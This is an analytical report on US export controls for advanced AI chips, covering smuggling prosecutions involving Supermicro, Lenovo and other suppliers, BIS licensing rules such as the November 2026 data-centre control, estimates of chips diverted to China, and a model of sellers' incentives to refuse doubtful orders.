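One of the alleged smugglers, Brian Raymond, was himself a supplier. According to Fortune (2025), the indictment describes him as the chief executive and sole owner of a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia chips. He allegedly supplied chips to Janford Realtor, the front company in Tampa, Florida, which paid him $2 million, according to Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*.

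The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) credits law enforcement with stopping the last two shipments and mentions no help from Nvidia or HPE. The public record does not show whether either company took part in the investigation. Maruccia reports that an Nvidia spokesman told reporters the company's export-control system tracks all sales of its chips, including older ones on the second-hand market. If so, Nvidia should have had useful records of Raymond's trade, but nobody has said publicly whether it gave them to investigators or noticed anything wrong before the arrests.

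The Wire China used court records to reconstruct Lenovo's part as the seller in the Texas case. In October 2024 Alan Hao Hsu bought 60 baseboards, each designed to hold up to eight chips, for $10.8 million. He told Lenovo's compliance team that the user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. For a second order, worth $55.6 million, he named an AI company in Thailand as the user. BIS detained the first shipment from that order in Atlanta in February 2025.

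Hsu then turned to warehouses around New York, where workers allegedly relabelled the chips. In May 2025 BIS agents "received information" about pallets in a New Jersey warehouse. They sent an undercover agent and removed the chips. The smugglers, believing thieves had taken them, paid a $1 million ransom into an account the government controlled. It is not clear who tipped off BIS. It might have been Lenovo, but it might also have been a warehouse worker or a rival.

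Lenovo says it made an ordinary domestic sale to a customer who lied about his identity and paperwork, and that it "fully cooperated with federal authorities". Nothing in the court documents indicates that Lenovo took part in the smuggling. But the company has not said what it handed over, or whether it did so before a subpoena arrived. It is also unclear when Lenovo learned about the detention in Atlanta, which should have made it suspicious of any further order from Hsu.

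Nvidia responded to the case by promising to work with its customers and the government to prevent "second-hand smuggling", according to Axios' *DOJ* (2025). The phrase does not describe Hsu's purchases well, because he bought from one of the main companies that build servers around Nvidia's chips.

Hsu has agreed to cooperate with the authorities and could receive a shorter sentence, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. The court had set his sentencing for 18 February 2026.

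Suppliers did most to stop the orders in the Georgia case, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes in detail. In October 2023 Tommy Shad English ordered 750 servers from a California hardware company, allegedly on behalf of a Thai firm. The order included 600 servers with chips that needed a licence for export to China, and English signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going there. In January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards the order.

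That month English asked the hardware company to add Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly to an email thread about an upcoming compliance review. The company replied that Zheng's firm was based in China and that it was "odd" to see nobody from the Thai buyer on the list. In February the chipmaker tried to verify the Thai user itself but failed, and the sale did not go through.

In April English tried to order another 500 servers from the same hardware company, this time in the name of a second Thai firm. That order also failed, but surprisingly he got as far as signing another end-user certificate. The hardware company may not have blocked him after the first order, or it may have kept talking to him at investigators' request. Prosecutors have not said which, and they have not named either company, though Gerut identifies the chips as Nvidia's.

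The suppliers' records are now among the strongest evidence in the case because they include two allegedly false certificates and an email in which the seller raised the problem. The defendants' messages are even more damaging. When Kelly drafted a pitch that mentioned customers in China, Zheng allegedly told him to remove every reference to the country.

No public record shows whether either supplier reported the orders to BIS. More than two years passed between the chipmaker's review and the criminal complaints. Nvidia told Gerut that its due diligence had led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers. That description fits this case well, but the company did not say which prosecutions it meant.

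### Supermicro after the charges

On the day prosecutors unsealed the indictment of Liaw, Chang and Sun, Supermicro put Liaw and Chang on leave, ended its contract with Sun, and said it had already been cooperating with the investigation (Supermicro, *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office*, 2026). Liaw resigned from the board the next day. According to *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* (Liang, 2026), by 24 March the company had no relationship with any of the three and had appointed an acting chief compliance officer.

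In April two independent directors began an inquiry. Scott Angel, a former Deloitte auditor, led it with Tally Liu, who chairs the board's audit committee. They hired the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson, which brought in forensic accountants from AlixPartners. The inquiry covered the sales in the indictment and a selection of other customers, so it was larger than the 2024 review of 11 export transactions.

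Supermicro (2026) announced the results on 20 August. The inquiry found no evidence that "any current member of senior management" had known of the alleged scheme, and it did not find that Supermicro had "directly sold" controlled products to known restricted parties. The company dismissed or disciplined several employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies, and the board adopted all the recommendations for improving compliance.

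These findings clear the company of less than they may appear to. The first does not cover Liaw, because he was no longer in senior management by then. The second would hold even if every allegation in the indictment were true, because the servers allegedly went to a Southeast Asian buyer that was not itself restricted. Supermicro did not publish the full report or describe what the dismissed employees had done. Mark Newman, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told Gerut that the company had "basically said, 'nothing to see here'".

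A shareholder, Apurva Bhuva, had already sued Supermicro, its chief executive Charles Liang and its finance chief David Weigand on 25 March, in the *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026). According to Alvarez & Marsal, the complaint alleges that Supermicro misled investors by not disclosing that a significant portion of its server sales to Chinese companies broke export law and that its compliance programme had serious weaknesses. *Super Micro Board Sued Over Alleged China Diversions* (Lotshaw, 2026) reports that in October another shareholder sued directors and officers on the company's behalf, in what is called a derivative suit, accusing them of enabling the alleged scheme.

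Supermicro continues to say it is cooperating with the authorities. In another investigation, Manhattan prosecutors are examining whether entities linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, helped smuggle Supermicro products, according to The Straits Times' *US probes if Alice Huang helped smuggle Super Micro products*. Supermicro says Megaspeed was never its customer.

### Witness, victim and possible defendant

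A supplier can be a witness, a victim and a suspect in the same case. Liang calls Supermicro a victim, which would be a fair description if its co-founder, Liaw, deceived its compliance staff. But BIS can attribute an employee's knowledge to the firm, and Liaw was a director as well as a senior executive. Evidence that he knew the servers were going to China could therefore help prosecutors convict him and help BIS build a case against Supermicro.

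The same document can help or hurt a supplier, depending on what the supplier did next. The Californian hardware company's email about the "odd" list of recipients makes the company look careful because the sale fell through. If the company had shipped the 600 controlled servers a week later, the email would have been strong evidence that it had ignored a red flag.

Lenovo has a similar problem with its file on Hsu. Hao Global was a shell company with virtually no assets, according to the US attorney quoted in KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Lenovo's records support its account if they show that it checked the company and that Hsu fooled it with convincing forgeries. But if they show that nobody asked how such a company could pay for $10.8 million of baseboards, they raise the question of whether Lenovo consciously disregarded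 the answer. Erich Grunewald, a researcher who has studied chip smuggling, asked The Wire China whether Lenovo should have done better due diligence.

The accused may want the supplier's records too. Liaw's lawyer has argued that Supermicro's response to the grand jury subpoena could contain material for the defence (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). Liaw might, for example, look for signs that other managers knew about and approved the sales. Sun could also provide information about the company. He pleaded guilty under an agreement with prosecutors, but any arrangement for him to cooperate is undisclosed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

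Shareholder suits make a supplier even more cautious with prosecutors. If Supermicro admitted that its compliance programme had failed, it might get credit for candour, but investors would try to use the admission to win damages. So its lawyers have a reason to keep its answers narrow, even if its managers want to help.

Investigators can limit the effect of this conflict by checking a supplier's account against evidence the supplier does not control. In the Lui case, they had bank records as well as sales papers. Freight companies know where they delivered the boxes, and the buyer's emails may show what the salesperson said. A supplier that expects investigators to obtain this evidence has less to gain by leaving things out.

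## How government licences depend on sellers' checks

BIS uses suppliers' information before a sale as well as after a crime. It decides whether to grant an export licence, but it often depends on the seller for facts about the buyer and the data centre. In 2026 BIS turned some of its recommended customer checks into legal conditions and greatly increased the number of sales that need a licence.

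### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to control diversion by requiring a licence for advanced chips throughout the world. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* made exceptions for destinations of less concern and created a route for pre-approved data centres. It also controlled the weights of some advanced AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training and needs in order to run. A customer could receive chips totalling 26.9 million TPP a year, roughly 1,700 H100s, without a licence, according to National Law Review (2026).

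The rule was due to take effect on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, told its officers not to enforce it and promised a replacement "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

The replacement took 18 months. In the meantime, according to Morgan Lewis, the administration applied many of the same controls and customer checks through agreements with particular countries or as conditions in individual cases. A seller might therefore have to investigate a data centre's customers for one project but not for a similar one elsewhere.

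### H200 chips for China

Until January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to send advanced chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning it would normally refuse them. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and the applicant must certify several facts about its own business and the buyer's.

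| Subject | What the applicant must certify or provide | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| US supply | The exports will not delay American orders or use foundry capacity needed for American customers | The applicant |
| Volume | China and Macau will receive no more than half the computing power that US customers have received in the same product | The applicant |
| Performance | An independent US laboratory will test a sample from every shipment before export | The laboratory |
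| Customer screening | The buyer has procedures to keep military users and listed parties from using the chips remotely | The buyer |
| Remote users | A list of intended renters from China, Macau, Russia and five other countries | The buyer |
| Security | A description of the physical security at the site | The buyer |

If Nvidia had delivered 200,000 H200 chips to American customers since the product's launch, it could send up to 100,000 to China and Macau. Nvidia can calculate this limit from its own sales records. The laboratory test is also fairly reliable, because the laboratory chooses the sample and must not have a financial stake in any party to the sale.

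The evidence about users is much weaker. The laboratory can confirm that a chip is an H200, but the applicant has to rely on the buyer to name its users. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate", though a Shanghai data centre's customer list is hard to verify from Washington. If the buyer rents out computing power, the applicant must also verify that nobody will transfer model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users. Weights are computer files, so a buyer could copy them without the chip seller finding out.

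Case-by-case review is available only for shipments from the United States to users in China or Macau. According to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026), applications to send the same chips from a third country still face a presumption of denial. This keeps the sales route short, since a distributor in Singapore cannot use the new policy to sell its stock. But a chip made in Taiwan has to enter the United States for testing, and on 14 January the president imposed a 25 per cent duty on imports of similar chips that do not help build the American technology supply chain.

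BIS expected about 100 more applications a year and estimated the extra paperwork at 28.3 hours in total, or 17 minutes per application. That might be enough time to fill in a form, but it is hardly enough to obtain and examine a Chinese data centre's screening procedures. The conditions have been little tested in practice, because Nvidia has since stopped selling H200 chips to China under licence.

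For most of 2026, a seller had to tell BIS more about the users of an H200 in Shanghai than about the users of a more powerful B200 in Malaysia. The sale to Malaysia needed no licence unless the buyer was a company from a restricted country or the seller knew of some other forbidden use or user.

### Chinese-owned companies outside China

Sales of advanced chips to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary have needed a licence since 17 November 2023. For the most powerful chips, the AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement into a new worldwide licence requirement. BIS then announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement* explains that this gave sellers reason to wonder whether the older requirement still applied.

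On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the older requirement still applied in every country outside the United States.

It is unclear how much hardware Chinese-owned companies bought while the position was uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* (2026) relays a claim that they acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. The guidance allowed genuine data-centre operators to keep using and servicing this hardware until further notice, provided they were otherwise following the rules.

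BIS can refuse such a sale only if the seller finds the Chinese parent and applies for a licence.

### The data-centre control

The November 2026 rule extended sellers' checks from a buyer's owners to its customers. Under new section 744.24 of the EAR, a seller needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that advanced chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to restricted-country companies. No licence exceptions apply, and BIS reviews applications case by case. The control covers data centres anywhere outside the United States. National Law Review notes that chips in an American data centre have not been exported, so the rule's text does not stop a Chinese company from renting them there.

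The control also covers some indirect use. If a Singaporean software company rents chips in Johor and trains a model for a retailer in Shenzhen, that computing power counts towards the limit. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), the same applies if the software company only takes part in the training or provides a finished model to the retailer. The server seller may therefore need to know about the customers of the data centre's clients.

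BIS expects a seller to obtain information about how the data centre checks its own customers, and to be able to produce that information later. The checks must cover whether people or companies in restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any customer. According to National Law Review, BIS included control to prevent Chinese companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. A seller that looked only at the registered address of each customer's parent could miss such control.

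If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a forbidden use. The seller can overcome the presumption by resolving the doubt before shipping. For example, if a German data centre refuses to name its customers because their identities are confidential, an independent auditor might be able to examine the list and confirm that no customer has Chinese owners, though BIS might not accept this.

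The presumption is a large change from BIS's general guidance, which lets a seller rely on what its customer says if it sees no red flags. Under the new control, the seller has to ask for the evidence even if nothing looks wrong, and a lack of evidence can count as knowledge. BIS's May 2025 guidance had already made a rental company's failure to vouch for its users a red flag.

A seller that ships without a licence must also tell the recipient in writing that switching to restricted rental later requires BIS's authorisation, and that the recipient must follow BIS's customer guidance. Like a signed end-user certificate, the notice cannot prevent a breach, but it makes it harder for the recipient to claim later that it did not know the rules.

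BIS treats such a switch as an in-country transfer, even if the operator stays the same. The data centre's owner or operator then needs the licence, whether or not it took part in the original export. National Law Review reports that BIS can also impose the requirement on a particular company by sending it a letter.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that resellers of foreign-made servers cannot rely on the control's usual exemption for products with little American content if a server contains covered American chips and anyone in the supply chain knows of a forbidden use.

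### How many chips reach the limit

TPP is a chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP. The number of H100s that reaches the limit is therefore:

12,000,000 / 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre can provide up to 757 H100s to restricted-country companies without exceeding 12 million TPP. A 758th would bring the total to 12,000,656.

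| Hardware | TPP per unit | Smallest number that exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| Server with eight H100s | 126,656 | 95 |
| B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack with 72 B300 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The limit will allow fewer chips as they become more powerful. A data centre that replaced 700 rented H100s with the same number of B200s would go from about 11 million TPP to 25 million, even if it kept the same customers.

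TPP measures speed, so the limit does not appear to depend on how long a customer uses the chips. A Chinese company that rented 758 H100s for a weekend would exceed the limit, while one that rented 700 all year would not, though the second company could do far more computing.

A customer cannot avoid the limit by splitting the chips between "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. But a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected providers without any of them exceeding the limit. Each provider's supplier would see only one of the five contracts. The company would find it difficult to train a single large model across the five sites, but it could run finished models or smaller experiments on them.

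It is also unclear whether a data centre must add up the chips it rents to unrelated Chinese companies. Two companies with 400 H100s each would be well below the limit separately but above it together. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds no clear answer in the rule, so a cautious seller should count the chips together.

### Licences by country

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, regardless of who rents them. BIS says these countries present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also threatens import restrictions and a worse status under US export controls for countries that tolerate evasion.

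BIS reviews applications for the five countries case by case. It considers the country's export controls and its cooperation with the agency, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A careful seller with an honest buyer could therefore lose a sale because of the Malaysian government's record on either.

The country requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. The seller must instead report the sale to BIS by the first business day of the month after delivery. This exemption saves the seller an application but makes its research into the parent company more important, because a false claim of American ownership would prevent BIS from reviewing the sale in advance.

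Sellers still need a licence for most buyers in the United Arab Emirates, although BIS's summary of the November rule does not list it with the five countries. Holland & Knight describes this requirement as new, but in practice it continues one that BIS kept in July. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moved the country to a more favoured group for many exports but kept the licence requirement for advanced chips, unless the recipient and every end user are on an approved list.

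The list covers Emirati government agencies, two Emirati AI companies and certain American AI companies with their subsidiaries. State-owned companies do not qualify automatically. The two Emirati companies must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their status. Other companies can apply too, and BIS will consider their compliance record. If a buyer is not on the list, the seller's application has a presumption of approval, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

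The end-use controls in part 744 of the regulations, which now include the data-centre control, still apply to sales to approved companies. If a seller knew that an approved company in Abu Dhabi would rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese firm, it would need a licence to supply that company. Unlike Nvidia's approved-buyer list, the Emirati list is public and has an official application process, but sellers still have to ask who will rent the chips.

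### One sale to Johor

In the earlier example, a Malaysian rental company ordered 1,000 servers, each with eight H100s, for a data centre in Johor. The seller has traced the company's ultimate parent. Even if the site now has enough electricity, the seller still has to decide whether it needs a licence.

The seller first checks where the customer's parent company is based. If the parent is in Shenzhen, the seller needs a licence under the requirement that BIS confirmed in May, and BIS will normally refuse it. If the parent is Malaysian, the seller needs a licence because the servers are going to Malaysia. If the parent is American, the seller doesn't need a licence on the basis of the destination country, but must then examine who will rent the servers.

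Suppose the parent is American, and Chinese companies will rent 90 of the 1,000 servers. Those 90 servers contain 720 chips totalling 11.4 million TPP, which is below the limit. If the Chinese companies rent 100 servers instead, the total rises to 12.7 million and the seller needs a licence under the data-centre control. The other 900 servers do not count towards the total.

| What the seller learns | What it must do |
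|---|---|
| The ultimate parent is Chinese | Apply for a licence, which BIS will normally refuse |
| The parent is Malaysian and Chinese companies rent 90 servers | Apply for a licence because the destination is Malaysia |
| The parent is American and Chinese companies rent 90 servers | Ship without a licence, send the written notice and report the sale to BIS |
| The parent is American and Chinese companies rent 100 servers | Apply for a licence because the rental exceeds 12 million TPP |
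| The parent is American and the company will not explain its customer checks | Resolve the doubt, apply for a licence or refuse the order |

These results assume that no buyer or renter is on the Entity List and that the seller knows of no military use. They also depend on the seller finding out fairly precisely how many servers are rented, since a customer list without quantities would not distinguish 90 servers from 100.

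Suppose the seller lawfully ships the servers to the American-owned company, and a year later Chinese customers increase their rental from 90 servers to 100. The data centre needs a licence before it provides the extra ten. The seller did not break the rule when it shipped, because the rule depends on what it knew then. But if the seller learns that the data centre provided them without a licence, it needs authorisation to continue servicing the servers involved.

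### Existing customers and past rentals

Data centres that already provide a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted-country companies have 90 days from 19 November 2026 to obtain a licence. If they continue without one after 17 February 2027, they may "face future export restrictions". The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that they must hold the licence by then, so a provider that applies immediately could still miss the deadline if BIS is slow to decide.

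Shipments already on their way on 19 November had a separate 30-day period in which to arrive. A server that did not need a licence for Malaysia before the rule could still be delivered there within that period, but stock still in the seller's warehouse did not qualify.

BIS also maintains that some past shipments of chips for rental already needed a licence. Since 2023 the EAR have required a licence for advanced chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in a restricted country. According to Holland & Knight, BIS wrote that this control "has never been limited" to cases where such a company receives or directly uses the hardware. BIS reads it as also applying when the company bought the chips indirectly or remotely used more than 50 per cent of the data centre's computing power.

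If a seller had delivered the Johor company's 1,000 servers in 2024, knowing that a Chinese company would rent 600 of them, BIS would now say that the seller needed a licence. But BIS advised in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014 that the EAR did not cover computing services, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The two positions are technically consistent, because the earlier advice concerned the rental service, while the 2023 control concerns delivery of the hardware needed to provide it. But a seller that read the earlier advice had little reason to make that distinction. Morrison Foerster also calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable".

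BIS tells companies that violated the older control to submit a voluntary self-disclosure, but Katten advises them to speak to a lawyer first. A seller that discloses would give BIS evidence of a violation that a court might not recognise. Other sellers may conclude that following BIS's published advice is not safe enough and refuse lawful business.

### BIS's reasons and the industry's objections

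BIS calls the data-centre control a "logical extension" of existing controls. A ban on selling chips to a Chinese company achieves much less if the company can rent the same chips in Malaysia to train an advanced model. BIS says such models could be used for weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation, among other purposes. It allows rental below the limit, and it exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, because it considers them less dangerous.

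The trade figures lend some support to BIS's concern. Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia became leading importers of AI chips as controls on China tightened, according to National Law Review. Some of those imports would have served lawful local demand or rental, so the figures do not measure diversion.

Lawyers who advise the industry object mainly to the cost and uncertainty of the new duties. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects data centres to need more information about their customers' customers, which may mean rewriting contracts at both levels. Data centres also need a way to measure the computing power each customer can use across linked sites. Katten recommends contractual bans on restricted use, rights to audit and suspend customers, and extra checks by banks that lend to data centres.

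This cost is probably bearable for a large order. At the price in the Lui indictment, $7.6 million for 27 H100 servers, the Johor order would cost about $280 million, so even a $1 million investigation would add less than 0.4 per cent. A data centre with only ten such servers has about 1.3 million TPP and cannot exceed the limit unless it is linked to other sites. Its supplier should be able to show that it is under the limit by confirming how many chips it has and that it has no such links, which costs much less than investigating every renter.

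The complaints about unclear wording are stronger. The rule does not define the "significant volume" that triggers the 90-day deadline. A&O Shearman thinks 12 million TPP may be a reasonable threshold, but a provider just below that figure cannot be certain that the deadline doesn't apply. Katten also finds that the rule treats recommender systems inconsistently. The regulation's text exempts them, but BIS says in its introduction that operators serving them may continue for 90 days and then need a licence.

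The exemption is also difficult for a seller to verify. A social media company may rent 2,000 chips to rank videos, but the same chips could train a model that generates videos, which would end the exemption. The seller must give BIS details of the customer, the computing power and the seller's own checks, but it would need continuing information from the data centre to know whether the use had changed.

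BIS (2026) says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. BIS may therefore have trouble answering questions about it quickly. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rule came out in the week after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia, when members of both parties were criticising the administration's policing of chip sales. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027 but must comply in the meantime.

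BIS could remove much of the uncertainty without weakening the control. It could define "significant volume" as more than 12 million TPP, say whether unrelated customers count together, and publish an example of sufficient evidence from a data centre. It could also let providers that applied before the deadline continue until it decides their cases.

### What a licence does to the seller's judgment

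A licence can protect a careful seller. If the seller tells BIS that Chinese companies will rent 60 servers in Johor and BIS approves the sale, BIS can hardly claim later that the rental was a red flag the seller ignored. The protection covers only what the seller disclosed. A seller that left out a Chinese investor might have obtained its licence with a misleading application, which could be worse for it than having no licence.

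A seller may also let BIS's decision replace its own judgment. It may check less thoroughly because it expects BIS to find any problem, while BIS may assume that the seller has already looked. If Company-1's purchases from Supermicro had needed licences, the applications might have relied on the allegedly false leases, and BIS could have approved the sales because of them.

Unlike an individual seller, BIS can compare licence applications from several companies. If Dell, Supermicro and HPE each apply to send 1,000 servers to the same Johor site, each order may look reasonable by itself. BIS can add them together and ask how a site with power for 1,000 servers will run 3,000. It can do this only if the sellers give exact installation addresses and its officers have time to compare the applications.

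The presumption of knowledge penalises a seller for leaving questions unanswered. A seller could otherwise benefit from knowing little about its customer's customers, but the presumption gives it a reason to demand the information and to turn down a data centre that refuses. Some sellers will go further and avoid whole countries, as Nvidia reportedly did when it halted shipments to Southeast Asia after the rule came out.

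Sellers would need to know less about their customers under a complete ban. To obey a ban on shipments to Malaysia, a seller would mainly need to know where the servers were going. To use the American-parent exemption, it must also find out who the customer's ultimate parent is, who rents the data centre, who owns those renters and how much computing power each renter receives. BIS accepts these extra checks because a ban would also stop sales to Malaysian hospitals, banks and universities.

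Even under a ban, sellers would need to check their customers. Chinese buyers who could no longer use Malaysian companies could set up front companies in another country where sellers did not need a licence, and sellers there would have to recognise them. The Commerce Secretary could add that country to the list, but probably only after enough chips had passed through it for someone to notice.

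## Whether policing by sellers reduces diversion

Sellers have stopped some suspicious orders. In the Georgia case, the first order that fell through included 600 servers with controlled chips, or 4,800 chips at eight per server. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 169,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024, so the order was equivalent to a little under 3 per cent of that total. The refusal may have reduced smuggling by less than this, because the buyers may have found the same hardware elsewhere.

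### How many chips have reached China

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate is based on computing power, so a single B200 counts as more than two H100s. The median would be roughly a third of the AI computing power in China. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

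The estimate combines two models. One starts from public allegations that hardware left lawful supply chains, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up nearly nine-tenths of that total, and nobody has proved how much hardware either sent to China. Epoch AI therefore lowers the total to account for false or exaggerated allegations, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling.

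A simplified version of this calculation shows how much the estimate depends on diversion that went unnoticed. It uses the middle of Epoch AI's ranges, with three-quarters of the Supermicro total and half of the Megaspeed total reaching China. Adding the smaller cases and allowing for 80 per cent accuracy in the reporting leaves about 153,000 H100-equivalents.

| Share of smuggling that has come to light | Implied total, in H100-equivalents |
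|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 190,000 |
| 25 per cent | 610,000 |
| 10 per cent | 1.5 million |

Epoch AI's full simulation of this model gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the detection rate accounts for most of the uncertainty. Nobody has measured that rate. Epoch AI chose a median of about 25 per cent for it, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. It gives the upper limit as 80 per cent in its main text but 60 per cent in a note.

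The other model multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Its inputs for 2024 are 38 to 150 sellers, most of them handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, and its median estimate is about 700,000 H100-equivalents. The model is based heavily on a report by the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), whose own median for 2024 was around 140,000 chips, so any agreement between the two groups' figures only weakly confirms either.

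The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips entered China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls in April 2025, according to Singh in *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs*. The newspaper relied on sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals. Reuters could not verify the figure. Epoch AI treats the $1 billion as a resale value and converts it to about 24,000 chips.

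Customs records provide similar evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Selling restricted chips is legal in China, so importers there have little reason to hide them from Chinese customs. But countries often count trade differently, and a server that travelled through Hong Kong might appear in one set of records and not the other.

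Culper Research's *NVIDIA (NVDA)* makes the largest claim, asserting that China still drove over 20 per cent of Nvidia's revenue from computing products in fiscal year 2026. Culper openly declares a short position, which means it profits if Nvidia's share price falls. Its figure is not an estimate of smuggling, because it combines illegal diversion with sales to Southeast Asian intermediaries, some of which may have been lawful. Some of its supporting details are still worth checking. According to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Stock Draws Attention As Culper Research Takes Short Position*, for example, Culper says that a company called Novagate set up a Malaysian subsidiary days after the April 2025 restrictions. A seller could confirm that date in the company register.

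### Why the totals do not measure the checks

None of these estimates can establish whether sellers' checks work, because none compares smuggling with what it would have been without them. Epoch AI's median estimate tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, although Nvidia had asked for spot checks in late 2024 and BIS had published its red flags for AI chips in May 2025. But the United States also stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, which gave Chinese buyers more reason to smuggle. Smuggling might have grown even faster without the checks.

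Better checks can make smuggling look worse. If an inspector finds that 500 servers are missing, the public total of alleged diversion rises, even though the servers disappeared months earlier.

Black-market prices are a little more informative, because effective checks should make smuggled chips more expensive. The reported premium over US prices rose from about 50 per cent for B200 products in July 2025 to nearly 100 per cent for B300 servers a year later. Smuggling may have become harder, or Chinese demand may have grown faster than supply. The two figures are also for different products.

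Records of refused orders would be the most useful evidence. If Dell, HPE and Supermicro each told BIS which buyers they had turned away, BIS could see whether those buyers got the same servers from another seller within a year, in which case the refusals had not reduced diversion.

An experiment could measure the effect of inspections. Nvidia could take 200 customers of similar risk and randomly choose 100 to visit within three months of delivery. After a year, it would count the servers at all 200 customers. If far fewer servers were missing from the inspected customers, the visits probably deterred diversion. Nvidia would have to keep the selection secret, or smugglers would use the other 100 customers.

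### When refusing an order pays

A seller's incentives can be written as a simple inequality. A company that cares only about money gains from refusing a doubtful order when

*q* × *d* × *k* × (*F* + *L*) > *M*

Here *q* is the chance that the buyer will divert the servers, *d* is the chance that the authorities find out, and *k* is the chance that they can then hold the seller liable. *F* is the penalty, and *L* is the profit on other trade that the seller would lose if penalised. *M* is the profit the seller gives up by refusing the sale.

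One example is the order of 1,000 servers for Johor, worth about $280 million. The maximum civil penalty is the greater of twice the transaction's value and a fixed sum of under $400,000, so *F* is at most $560 million. The criminal fine of up to $1 million per violation adds little. This example assumes that a server builder would earn 10 per cent on the order, or $28 million. It also assumes that *q* is 50 per cent, *d* is Epoch AI's 25 per cent, and *k* is 20 per cent because the seller can usually say it did not know. For now, *L* is zero.

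| Assumption changed | Expected cost of shipping | Profit lost by refusing | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $14 million | $28 million | Ship |
| BIS settles for 30 per cent of the maximum | $4.2 million | $28 million | Ship |
| The chance of discovery doubles to 50 per cent | $28 million | $28 million | Neither |
| The chance of liability rises to 80 per cent | $56 million | $28 million | Refuse |
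| A penalty also costs the seller $1 billion in other profits | $39 million | $28 million | Refuse |
| Another customer will buy the servers, so refusing costs only $1.4 million | $14 million | $1.4 million | Refuse |

The order's value and the maximum penalty come from real figures, but the other numbers are guesses. The exercise still shows that fines alone may not persuade a seller to turn down an order that has an even chance of ending up in China. The threat to the seller's other business matters more, because a large server builder could lose its right to export or its supply of Nvidia chips, and either loss might cost it over $1 billion.

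A small reseller has much less to lose. If it has $5 million in assets and closes after one sale, BIS cannot collect $560 million from it. Its expected cost on the same assumptions is $125,000, so the main deterrent for its owner is prison.

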